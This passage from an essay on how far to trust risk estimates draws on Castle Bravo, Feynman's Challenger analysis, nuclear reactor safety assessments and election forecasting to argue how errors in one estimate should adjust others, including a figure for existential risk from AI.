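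An independent second argument also helps. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes made by the collider. They should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case natural black holes would have stopped inside the Earth and already harmed it. If both arguments were wrong, black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

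### Castle Bravo and the space shuttle

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the physics but left the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. Lithium-7 supplied most of the energy.

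This error was small, between 0.3 and 0.6 orders of magnitude. But it had a specific cause, so it should have carried over in full to any other prediction that left out lithium-7, and hardly at all to the rest of the designers' physics.

NASA made a much larger error about the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Challenger. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

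There was already evidence against that figure. Solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on the Challenger, had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Hot gas had also eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. Feynman replied that the engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of danger.

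The engineers' estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight was a thousand times the managers' estimate. After one loss, someone who had been 99% sure that the managers were right should have become about 90% sure that the engineers were. A single disaster can raise a very low risk estimate far more than a century without one can lower a moderate estimate.

Feynman then investigated other parts of the shuttle to see whether the weaknesses behind the accident were confined to the boosters. The main engines had worked perfectly on the Challenger's last flight, but he found the same gradual lowering of standards there. NASA at first required engines to run in tests for twice as long as they would be used, but it ended up allowing turbine blades to run for as long as the earliest recorded crack had taken to appear. Managers again put the chance of an engine causing a failure at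 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300.

By contrast, Feynman saw no decline in standards for the flight software. A separate team tried to break every new version, as a suspicious customer might, and treated any mistake it found as very serious.

Nearly all of the doubt raised by the first failure applied to the engines and almost none to the software, so a rule that carries over half of the doubt would have been wrong in both cases. Feynman learned this by checking whether people in each part of the organisation had behaved in the way that caused the first failure.

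### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by *probabilistic safety assessment*. They list the events that could start one, trace how each might lead to further failures, and add up the probabilities. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compares typical results with what happened over the 10,000 to 15,000 years of operation that the world's reactors had accumulated. The expected numbers below use the most pessimistic of the typical estimates.

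| Event | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor's core | About 1 | 3 to 5 |
| Large release of radioactivity | About 0.1 | 2 to 4 |

The observed numbers vary because the three reactor failures at Fukushima in 2011 can be counted as one event or three. Counting them as one is safer, since a single tsunami caused all three.

Sornette and colleagues warn that such small numbers are unreliable. If the expected number of core accidents was 1, the chance of three or more was about 8%. The two large releases are harder to explain by chance, since with 0.1 expected, the chance of two or more was about 0.5%. But the predictions were for light water reactors, and the Chernobyl reactor was a different type. Without Chernobyl, only one large release remains, and the chance of at least one was about 10%.

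A wider comparison, based on a database of 99 nuclear incidents, gives stronger evidence. Sornette and colleagues found that incidents costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the older safety studies had estimated. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) report in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that almost all other studies of past accidents also found a higher risk than safety assessments implied.

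Specialists reply that the method is sound but that most assessments are limited in scope. Many cover only faults that begin inside the plant during normal operation. This defends the method well, but it means the published figures cover only part of the risk. They are P(X|A), where A includes the assumption that nothing the assessment leaves out will start an accident.

Safety has also improved. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents costing over $20 million were much rarer per reactor after Chernobyl than in the 1970s, so the historical average would overstate the present risk. But Fukushima alone caused about 60% of the total damage from all 174 accidents in their database, so missing one scenario can make a large difference to a risk estimate.

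### Methods that lean one way

The reactor assessments were too low for an identifiable reason, and other methods also have typical errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after dividing the campaign into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was treating the stages as too independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive the first few was more likely to survive the rest. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument about AI risk may give too low a figure for the same reason.

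People who know little about a danger often overestimate its probability. titotal imagines a man who is asked for the probability of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years and answers 5%, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is roughly 700 times too high. If someone's estimates fail for this reason, their estimates of other unfamiliar dangers should come down too.

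Knowing how an estimate was made therefore often shows which way to correct the next one. This also applies to the recalculation used as the check. Halstead estimated climate risk by adding up known mechanisms, as reactor engineers do, so his figure may be too low for the same reason theirs were. If Halstead's error accounts for half of the hundredfold gap between his estimate and Ord's, measured in powers of ten, then Ord's was only 10 times too high. The likely bias then falls from a factor of 10 to about 3. With half of that bias carrying over, again in powers of ten, a 10% estimate for AI would fall only to about 6%.
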